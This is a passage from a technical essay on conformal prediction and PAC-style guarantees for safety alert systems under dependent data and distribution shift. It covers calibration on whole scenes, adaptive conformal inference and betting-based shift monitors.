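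The earlier result of Oliveira and colleagues has √(τ/n) in place of τ/n, apart from logarithmic factors. For τ = 50 and n = 1,000, that is 22% instead of 5%. In simulations with a million trials per setting, Barber and Pananjady found that the loss behaved like τ/n. They also proved that, at a 5% target, the loss for some stationary processes is nearly a quarter of their bound, so no one can tighten the bound much without further assumptions.

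A model trained on the data just before the calibration period needs a second gap, because its first calibration scores may be unusually good. Models that use the last few observations, as traffic forecasters do, add another small term. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) extends this work to the jackknife, which uses the same data for training and calibration.

### The failure rate over a whole test set

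The bound of Barber and Pananjady is about one case, and failures may still cluster. Oliveira and colleagues have a separate theorem about the fraction of failures in a test set. With probability at least 1 − δ<sub>cal</sub> − δ<sub>test</sub>,

(number of failures)/N ≤ ε + ε<sub>cal</sub> + ε<sub>test</sub>.

The first margin allows for a misleading calibration set, and the second allows for clusters among the test cases. Both margins shrink as the two sets grow, unlike the Markov bound for arbitrary dependence.

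To prove it, they split the sequence into blocks and treat the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks as two separate groups. If the blocks are long, those within each group are far enough apart to be nearly independent. The proof then applies Bernstein's inequality to the block totals and reserves part of δ for the remaining dependence.

The margins can be very wide. For the process with persistent scores, at a 5% target and 95% overall confidence, they add up to about 45 percentage points with 10,000 calibration and 10,000 test cases, and to about 4 points with a million of each. The actual fluctuation is much smaller. If a fixed cut-off has a true failure rate of 5%, the observed rate over 10,000 cases from this process has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The margins are wider because the theorem has to cover every process with the same mixing coefficients, including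 less well-behaved ones.

### How many examples are independent?

Learning theorists have long used such blocks to get PAC guarantees from dependent data. The resulting bounds look like the i.i.d. ones, with n replaced by a smaller number, the effective sample size.

A simple version for the warning system is to use only m examples from a long recording, spaced so far apart that they are nearly independent. If β is the mixing coefficient for that spacing, treating the m examples as independent changes any probability by at most (m − 1)β. Engineers who set the cut-off at the highest of the m scores therefore have an (ε, δ) guarantee if

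(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> + (m − 1)β ≤ δ.

For the persistent scores with ε = δ = 5%, 64 examples spaced 81 dangers apart are enough. Collecting them requires a recording of 5,104 successive dangers, whereas 59 would be enough if the dangers were independent. Engineers who knew exactly how the scores persist could use every danger and would need only 589, because the score takes a fresh value about once every ten dangers.

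The conformal guarantee is again easier to meet. With the same 5,104 dangers, Barber and Pananjady's bound adds about 1.5 percentage points, so a conformal method run at 3.5% has a marginal failure probability of at most 5%. Its cut-off can be the 178th highest score of the whole recording, which should cause fewer false alarms. As in the i.i.d. case, part of the difference arises because the conformal guarantee bounds only the average failure probability. The rest comes from discarding 80 of every 81 examples, which the conformal method avoids.

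Examples that come in groups also carry less information than the same number of independent examples. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works out the extreme case, in which all the scores in a group are practically equal. Suppose the engineers have 60 dangerous examples, five from each of 12 scenes. In this extreme case, the five highest scores all come from one scene, so the third highest score is practically the highest of 12 independent scores. For a danger in a new scene, the marginal failure probability is therefore 1/13, or 7.7%, rather than the 3/61, or 4.9%, given by the rank count.

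Dependence weakens a PAC certificate more. An engineer who treated the 60 scores as independent and used the highest would calculate a 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or 4.6%, chance that p exceeds 5%. The true chance is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 54%.

### What happens to the Beta law

For i.i.d. data, the realised failure rate follows a Beta distribution. Ramos and colleagues ask how shift and dependence alter this whole distribution.

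They find that dependence among calibration cases changes the distribution of the cut-off, as in the example with 12 scenes. A shift in the test cases leaves the cut-off unchanged but changes the failure rate at that cut-off. Each old failure rate then corresponds to exactly one new rate, so the shift stretches or squeezes the Beta distribution into a new shape. The word "transported" in the title refers to this change of shape.

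Their main example has 30 calibration cases, a 10% target failure rate and normally distributed prediction errors. Without a shift, the probability that the realised failure rate exceeds 15% is about 15%. If the errors on new cases are 10% larger, the average failure rate rises by about three percentage points, and by their formula the probability of a rate above 15% more than doubles, to 32%.

When the new distribution has no exact formula, the Wasserstein distance can measure how much it differs from the Beta law. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The marginal failure probability cannot change by more than this distance. The distance also gives a looser bound on the probability of a badly calibrated system.

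With time series, the failure probability for a fixed calibration set also depends on how far ahead the test case lies. Ramos and colleagues study scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where each score is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus random noise. In the long run, 5% of scores exceed a cut-off of 1.645. With this cut-off and a multiple of 0.9, the next case fails with probability 25% if the last calibration score was 1.5, and below 0.01% if it was 0. Twenty steps after a score of 1.5, the failure probability has fallen to 7%.

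A PAC guarantee for mixing data limits the long-run failure rate but not the risk of failure at the next moment. The conformal guarantee doesn't limit that risk either, because it averages over all the data, including the last calibration score.

### Which assumptions can engineers check?

| Method | What has to be true | What data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights | The ratio is known, and outcomes for a given input have not changed | Inputs without labels reveal the ratio; only new labelled cases reveal a change in outcomes |
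| Fixed weights for drift | The total variation distances are small | Very little in advance |
| Conformal prediction on a mixing series | The process is stationary and dependence fades fast enough | Short-range dependence, but not the absence of long-range dependence |
| PAC bound on a mixing series | The same, with a known limit on β | The same |

The first row is the easiest to check, but labelled examples of danger are scarce. If it also snows at night in the new country, the weights for night and day will be wrong, and comparing how often people drive at night will not reveal the error.

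With Barber and colleagues' method, the engineers can choose sensible weights from a rough idea of the drift, such as a belief that recent cases are more relevant. But they need the distances themselves to calculate the bound. Barber and colleagues write that it is an open question whether data can show that the loss of coverage is small.

Many textbook models have the mixing property. Oliveira and colleagues list Markov chains and common models of financial volatility, some of which have mixing coefficients that shrink exponentially. Engineers who trust such a model can assume mixing. They cannot establish it from a recording alone, because a cause that changes once in several years, such as the design of road markings, may stay constant throughout the recording.

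Mixing is not always necessary. In the earlier example, where every car shares a randomly picked camera model, the dependence between scores never fades, so β stays large. But the data are exchangeable, so the conformal guarantee still holds exactly. Barber and Pananjady state their main theorem in terms of a weaker condition that also covers this case.

Tests of exchangeability can detect some violations as outcomes arrive, and some online methods control the long-run failure rate on any sequence by adjusting the cut-off. Before deployment, what engineers can control most is how they sample. If they draw calibration scenes at random from the roads, seasons and hours in which drivers will use the system, the sampling design makes calibration and test cases exchangeable for as long as those conditions last.

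## Can a guarantee cover a whole sequence?

Careful sampling makes the conformal guarantee hold for a single moment, but not for a whole scene that a driver passes through. Engineers can cover a whole scene by calibrating on scenes instead of moments. If conditions may change after deployment, they can also adjust the cut-off as outcomes arrive, which keeps the long-run failure rate near its target. Alternatively, they can run a test that raises an alarm when new cases stop resembling old ones.

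### Calibrating on whole scenes

Suppose the engineers have 19 scenes, each with at least one danger, and know the forecast score of every danger. They score each scene by its highest-scoring danger, because the system is most likely to miss that one. They then set the cut-off at the highest of the 19 scene scores.

In a new dangerous scene, the system misses at least one danger exactly when the scene's score is above the cut-off. If all 20 scenes are exchangeable, this happens with probability at most 1/20, or 5%, by the same rank count as for single moments. The moments within a scene may depend on one another in any way, and scenes may differ in length.

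The older approach, the union bound, needs 399 examples from different scenes to give the same guarantee for a scene with 20 dangers. In *Safe-Ballbot*, Vu and Nguyen (2026) plan paths for a robot that balances on a ball, enlarging each moving obstacle by a conformal margin for the error in its predicted position. Their guarantee covers one time step. Extending it to N steps means dividing the error level by N, which makes the margins larger. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls the union bound "naive" and gets tighter regions by using a single score for the whole trajectory.

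The scene method needs fewer scenes than the union bound but about the same number of labelled moments, since 19 scenes with 20 dangers each contain 380 dangers. Its cut-off also adapts to the dependence within scenes. If the scores in a scene were independent, the cut-off would be the highest of 380 independent scores, almost as strict as the union bound's. If the score stays the same throughout a scene, the cut-off is the highest of only 19 independent scores, which causes fewer false alarms. The union bound uses the highest of 399 scores in both cases.

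The engineers can also choose what counts as a failed scene. The table assumes 20 dangers per scene and a 5% target. Nineteen scenes are enough for every row. The last column shows how many single dangers would be needed to get the same result using Markov's inequality.

| Score of a scene | Outcome with probability at most 5% | Examples needed with single dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest forecast score | At least one miss | 399 |
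| Second highest | At least two misses | 199 |
| Lowest | All 20 missed | 19 |

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) relaxes the maximum in a similar way, by using a quantile of the step scores in each trajectory. Noise in the scores made the maximum too strict, and the quantile lets a small share of steps fall beyond the threshold.

The last row suits a system that needs to sound only one alert. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a robot's spill detector on trajectories that ended in a spill. It scores each trajectory by the highest spill probability the model predicted at any step, so a trajectory counts as missed only if the detector flagged none of its steps.

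Feldman and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for whole robot runs, although they calibrate only on the state in which each run became unsafe. If the system recognises that state, it has issued at least one alert, so at most a share ε of unsafe runs pass without one. They tested this on a simulated quadcopter that had no information about where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights. With 25 crashes for calibration and ε = 20%, the probability of a crash without warning is at most 20% × 52% = 10.4%. None of 50 test flights with the warning system ended in a collision. If the true rate were 10.4%, the probability of that result would be only 0.4%, so the true rate was probably well below the bound. One likely reason is that alerts issued before the unsafe state also count.

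### What the worst moment costs

Scoring a run by its maximum lets one difficult moment determine the cut-off for all the others. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates an alarm on successful runs, to limit the share of such runs with any false alarm. It describes the maximum over a run as simple but conservative. As an alternative, it computes the average score at each point in the task and calibrates on the largest deviation from that average. The threshold can then be high during stages where high scores are normal and low elsewhere. The averages must come from runs outside the calibration set, or the rank count no longer applies.

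The drawback is easy to see in robots that follow spoken or written directions. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies programs that navigate photographic models of real buildings from instructions such as "enter the second door". At each step the program assigns probabilities to the possible moves. The conformal method turns these into a set of plausible moves, and the program can ask for help when the set is large. A failure is a step at which the set omits the correct move.

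The simplest step score is (1 − p) / (2 − m), where p is the probability the program gives the correct move and m is the highest probability it gives any move. Dividing by 2 − m admits more moves when the program is unsure. Each calibration route contributes only its highest step score, so the sets of admitted moves contain the correct move at every step of a new route with probability at least 1 − ε.

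At a 10% target, Feliren and colleagues compared this with ordinary calibration on pooled steps, using a navigation program called DUET in buildings that were not in the calibration data:

| Calibration unit | Steps with the correct move in the set | Average number of moves in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 85.4% | 2.6 |
| Whole routes | 96.5% | 6.7 |

Feliren and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the first row to dependence between steps. But the change of buildings probably explains much of it, because pooled calibration on many routes from the same buildings should give roughly the right average over steps even when the steps are dependent.

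The theorem is about whole routes, a stricter test than single steps. Over 300 random splits of one pool of routes, the share of routes without a failure was on average within 0.2 percentage points of its target, as random splitting ensures. In the new buildings, the share fell below its target in five of six combinations of program and dataset. The claim that the method meets its targets there concerns only single steps. Calibrating on whole routes removes the problem of dependence within a route, but not the problem of a changed distribution.

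Larger sets were still useful as a signal to ask for help. DUET alone completed 71.2% of routes. When a simulated helper supplied the correct move whenever the set had more than eight moves, it completed 91.1%, with help 32.3% of the time. Feliren and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover these assisted routes, because each intervention changes what the robot sees next. The same caution applies when a driver brakes after an alert, because braking changes the rest of the scene.

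### Scenes as independent trials

If the scenes are i.i.d., the PAC calculation also applies to them. If the engineers set the cut-off at the highest of 59 scene scores, they can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future dangerous scenes will contain a miss. Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, teach a version that uses the Hoeffding margin and would need 600 scenes. The difference matters more here than before because each example is now a fully labelled scene.

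Once the calibration set is fixed, the number of failed scenes has a binomial distribution, so at a failure rate of 5% per scene the probability of 100 or more failures in 1,000 scenes is again less than one in a billion. If each scene has 20 dangers, fewer than 100 failed scenes means fewer than 2,000 misses among 20,000 dangers. With a 5% failure probability per danger, Markov's inequality only bounds the probability of 2,000 or more misses at 50%. The first bound is tighter because it assumes that the scenes are independent, which the engineers can often defend even when independence of the moments is implausible.

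Anyone calibrating on scenes still has to decide where a scene ends. If the chance of a miss is up to 5% per dangerous scene, a driver whose journey includes ten independent dangerous scenes has up to a 40% chance of at least one miss. Calibrating on whole journeys would bring this down to 5%, but journeys are harder to collect, and their worst scores are higher because they are longer, so the alert would sound more often.

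The share of failed scenes can also differ greatly from the share of missed dangers. In the earlier example, the system fails only in the 5% of scenes that have 20 dangers. The scene guarantee holds, but the system misses 51% of all dangers.

### Steering the long-run failure rate

Calibration on scenes still needs new scenes to be exchangeable with old ones. Gibbs and Candès dropped that requirement by giving up any claim about the probability of a particular failure. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the nominal level of a conformal predictor after every outcome. Let α<sub>t</sub> be the level for danger t, and let F<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the system misses it and 0 otherwise. The update is

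α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(ε − F<sub>t</sub>),

where γ is a step size. With ε = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the cut-off stricter, and a catch raises it by 0.05 points. Nine catches therefore cancel one miss.

If the level falls below 0, the alert always sounds, so the system misses nothing and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the alert never sounds, so the system misses every danger and the level falls. No single step is larger than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

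Adding up the first T updates gives

α<sub>T+1</sub> − α<sub>1</sub> = γ(Tε − S),

where S is the number of misses so far. Dividing by γT shows that the gap between the observed failure rate and the target is the total change in the level divided by γT. Since the change is limited,

|S/T − ε| ≤ (max(α<sub>1</sub>, 1 − α<sub>1</sub>) + γ)/(γT).

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 and an initial level of 10%. With these values, the failure rate is within 18 percentage points of its target after 1,000 steps and within 1.8 points after 10,000.

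The bound is tighter for too many failures, which is the direction that matters for safety. Too many misses push the level down, and it can only fall from 10% to −0.5%. The failure rate can therefore exceed the target by at most 10.5%/(0.005 × T), which is 2.1 points after 1,000 steps and 0.21 after 10,000. This means the system can never have more than 21 misses above 10% of the dangers so far. The 18-point bound applies only to having too few failures.

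The derivation does not use probability, so the result holds for every sequence of dangers. Even if an adversary watched the cut-off and chose each danger to cause a miss, there would be at most 121 misses in the first 1,000. By contrast, if each of 1,000 dangers has a 10% chance of being missed, Markov's inequality allows up to a 50% chance of 200 or more misses.

The method requires checking after each danger whether the system missed it, which is difficult if drivers brake after alerts. Engineers could also update once per scene, setting F<sub>t</sub> to 1 if the scene contained any miss. The bound would then apply to the share of scenes with at least one miss.

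### A correct frequency with useless alerts

The bound of Gibbs and Candès limits how often failures happen, not the probability that the next danger will be a failure. A system could ignore its forecasts, keep the alert on through nine dangers, switch it off for the tenth, and repeat. Its long-run failure rate would be exactly 10%, and the bound would hold for it as well as for a good system. Yet the alert would carry no information during the first nine dangers, and the system would be certain to miss the tenth.

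It also allows runs of failures. Starting from a level of 10%, an adversary could cause 23 misses in a row before the alert began to sound all the time. If a long series of easy dangers had first raised the level to nearly 100%, the adversary could cause more than 200 misses in a row.

Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse a close relative of the method that moves the cut-off itself. If q<sub>t</sub> is the cut-off and η<sub>t</sub> the step size, the rule is

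q<sub>t+1</sub> = q<sub>t</sub> + η<sub>t</sub>(F<sub>t</sub> − ε).

They state that with a fixed step size, the failure probability of the next case never stops returning arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, even on i.i.d. data. With small steps these swings are very rare, because each one requires a long run of unlucky outcomes.

Shrinking the steps solves this. If the sum of the step sizes is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, and if the distribution of scores settles down, the failure probability of the next case converges to ε. For scores between 0 and B and steps that never grow, the failure rate on an arbitrary sequence is still within

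(B + η<sub>1</sub>)/(η<sub>T</sub>T)

of its target. The price is a weaker bound. With B = 1 and steps of t<sup>−0.6</sup>, it is 5 percentage points after 10,000 cases, compared with 2 for a fixed step of 0.005. A system whose steps have become tiny also responds slowly to a sudden change.

Other refinements are designed to respond quickly without constant swings. Gibbs and Candès found that larger steps suit faster shifts, but engineers rarely know in advance how fast conditions will change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) runs several step sizes side by side and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. It bounds how far the level strays from the one that would have given the right failure rate over short stretches of time. The bound is tighter when conditions change less, and the method does not require the size of the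 change as an input. This is closer to a guarantee about the next case, but it still applies to an average over a stretch.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) keeps the same update for the level but revises the past errors that determine the prediction set. The original long-run guarantee still holds because its proof depends only on the sequence of failures and on the sets growing or shrinking with the level.

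*CoCoNav* (2026) applies online calibration to a robot that moves through crowds. The robot can check a forecast of where people will be several steps ahead only once that time arrives, so the method keeps a separate threshold for each forecast distance and updates it with a delay. Its guarantee limits how often the one-step forecasts are wrong. Part of the proof relies on making the next prediction region infinite when past errors reach a set limit. An infinite region cannot be wrong, but it leaves the robot no space that counts as free, so in the worst case the guarantee still depends on useless predictions.

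### Betting against exchangeability

Engineers who rely on exchangeability can test it while the system runs. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated on fresh data every week for 100 weeks, would have a 99.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A conformal test martingale keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%, however long it runs.

The test is a betting game. When a danger's score arrives, its conformal p-value is its rank among all scores so far, scaled to between 0 and 1, with small values for unusually high scores. For exchangeable data with random tie-breaking, these p-values are independent and uniform, as with the online failures described earlier. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each danger arrives, chooses a payoff for every possible p-value. The payoff for the p-value that occurs multiplies the bettor's money. Payoffs can't be negative and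 must average 1 over a uniform p-value, so the bet is fair if the data are exchangeable.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the payoff

(1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2),

with λ between 0 and 1. For λ = ½, it is 1.33 when p is 0 and 0.67 when p is 1. Suppose a software update makes dangers look safer to the forecasting model, and p-values of about 5% start to arrive one after another. Each multiplies the bettor's money by 1.3, so a bettor with one unit passes 20 units after 12 dangers.

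The engineers raise the alarm when the money reaches 20 units. To see why false alarms are rare, suppose the bettor stops playing at that moment. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average, so the expected amount of money after any number of rounds is still one unit. If the bettor reaches 20 units with probability r, the expected amount is at least 20r, so r is at most 1/20. The argument works for any number of rounds, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the system. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

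The bettor must look only at the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that a bettor who uses the full data has no useful bet that is fair under every exchangeable distribution. For example, a bet that pays when the next forecast score is above 7 is profitable if nearly all scores are above 7, which can happen with i.i.d. data. Ranks have known odds whatever the distribution, so bets on ranks can be fair.

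*WATCH* (2025) extends these tests to weighted p-values for monitoring deployed AI systems. The weights can correct for expected changes in the mix of inputs, such as more night driving, so that these changes need not set off the alarm.

### Detecting a late change

Standard conformal martingales are slow to react when a system has run normally for months before a change. Each new score joins the comparison set, so scores from after the change soon make one another look ordinary. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a recent method that avoids this by comparing every new score with a fixed reference set.

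A fixed reference set brings back the problem of a misleading calibration sample, since all later p-values share its errors. The method therefore deducts enough from each bet to cover the reference set's likely error. If α is the permitted false alarm probability for a good reference set and δ is the probability of a bad one, the overall probability of a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% when both are 5%. The test also assumes i.i.d. data.

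The fee also slows detection, because a bettor who keeps betting while nothing is wrong steadily loses money and has to win it back after the change. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the earlier method's typical delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal cases. Their solution is to divide the initial money among many bettors, one for each possible starting time, who hold their shares until then. The bettor who starts just after the change has no losses to win back, but starts with only a small share of the money.

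That share determines the delay, because a bettor with roughly 1/4,000 of the money must multiply that share by 80,000 instead of 20 to set off the alarm. Since money grows exponentially once the bets are winning, this takes about four times as long. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and that no method with a lifetime limit on false alarms can do better than logarithmic growth for all possible change times. In tests on simulated data and corrupted photographs, where the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, their method detected it two to five times faster than earlier martingales.

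### A quiet monitor

The limit on false alarms does not limit how often the monitor misses a change. Suppose a new kind of road gives 10% of dangers a higher score than any seen before and leaves the other 90% unchanged. A cut-off that used to miss 5% of dangers now misses 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5%, but the average rank rises only from 50% to 55%. With the simplest version of the fee and δ = 5%, Liu and colleagues' bets become profitable only if the average rank moves by more than 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 reference cases, or 17.7 points for 59. If the engineers have only 59 dangerous examples, this monitor will probably not raise an alarm when the miss rate nearly triples.

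A bet on misses works better here. Suppose the engineers have a large calibration set, update it after every danger, and multiply the money by 2.9 after a miss and by 0.9 after a catch. This bet is fair at a 5% miss rate, since 5% × 2.9 + 95% × 0.9 = 1. If the miss rate is 14.5%, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 47 dangers. The system has missed about seven of them by then, so even a well-chosen bet detects the problem only after some harm.

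The same bet would usually lose money if misses came in clusters but their overall rate stayed at 5%. To detect clusters, the bettor would have to stake more on a miss when the previous case was also a miss, which the rules allow because a bet may depend on earlier p-values. Bettors can profit only from the kinds of departure their bets are designed to detect.

Monitors also differ in the data they need. The miss-based bet requires the true outcome of each danger. Liu and colleagues monitor scores computed from the inputs alone, because labels often arrive late or never. Such a monitor can detect new roads or a dirty camera lens, but not a change in how other drivers respond to situations that look the same as before.
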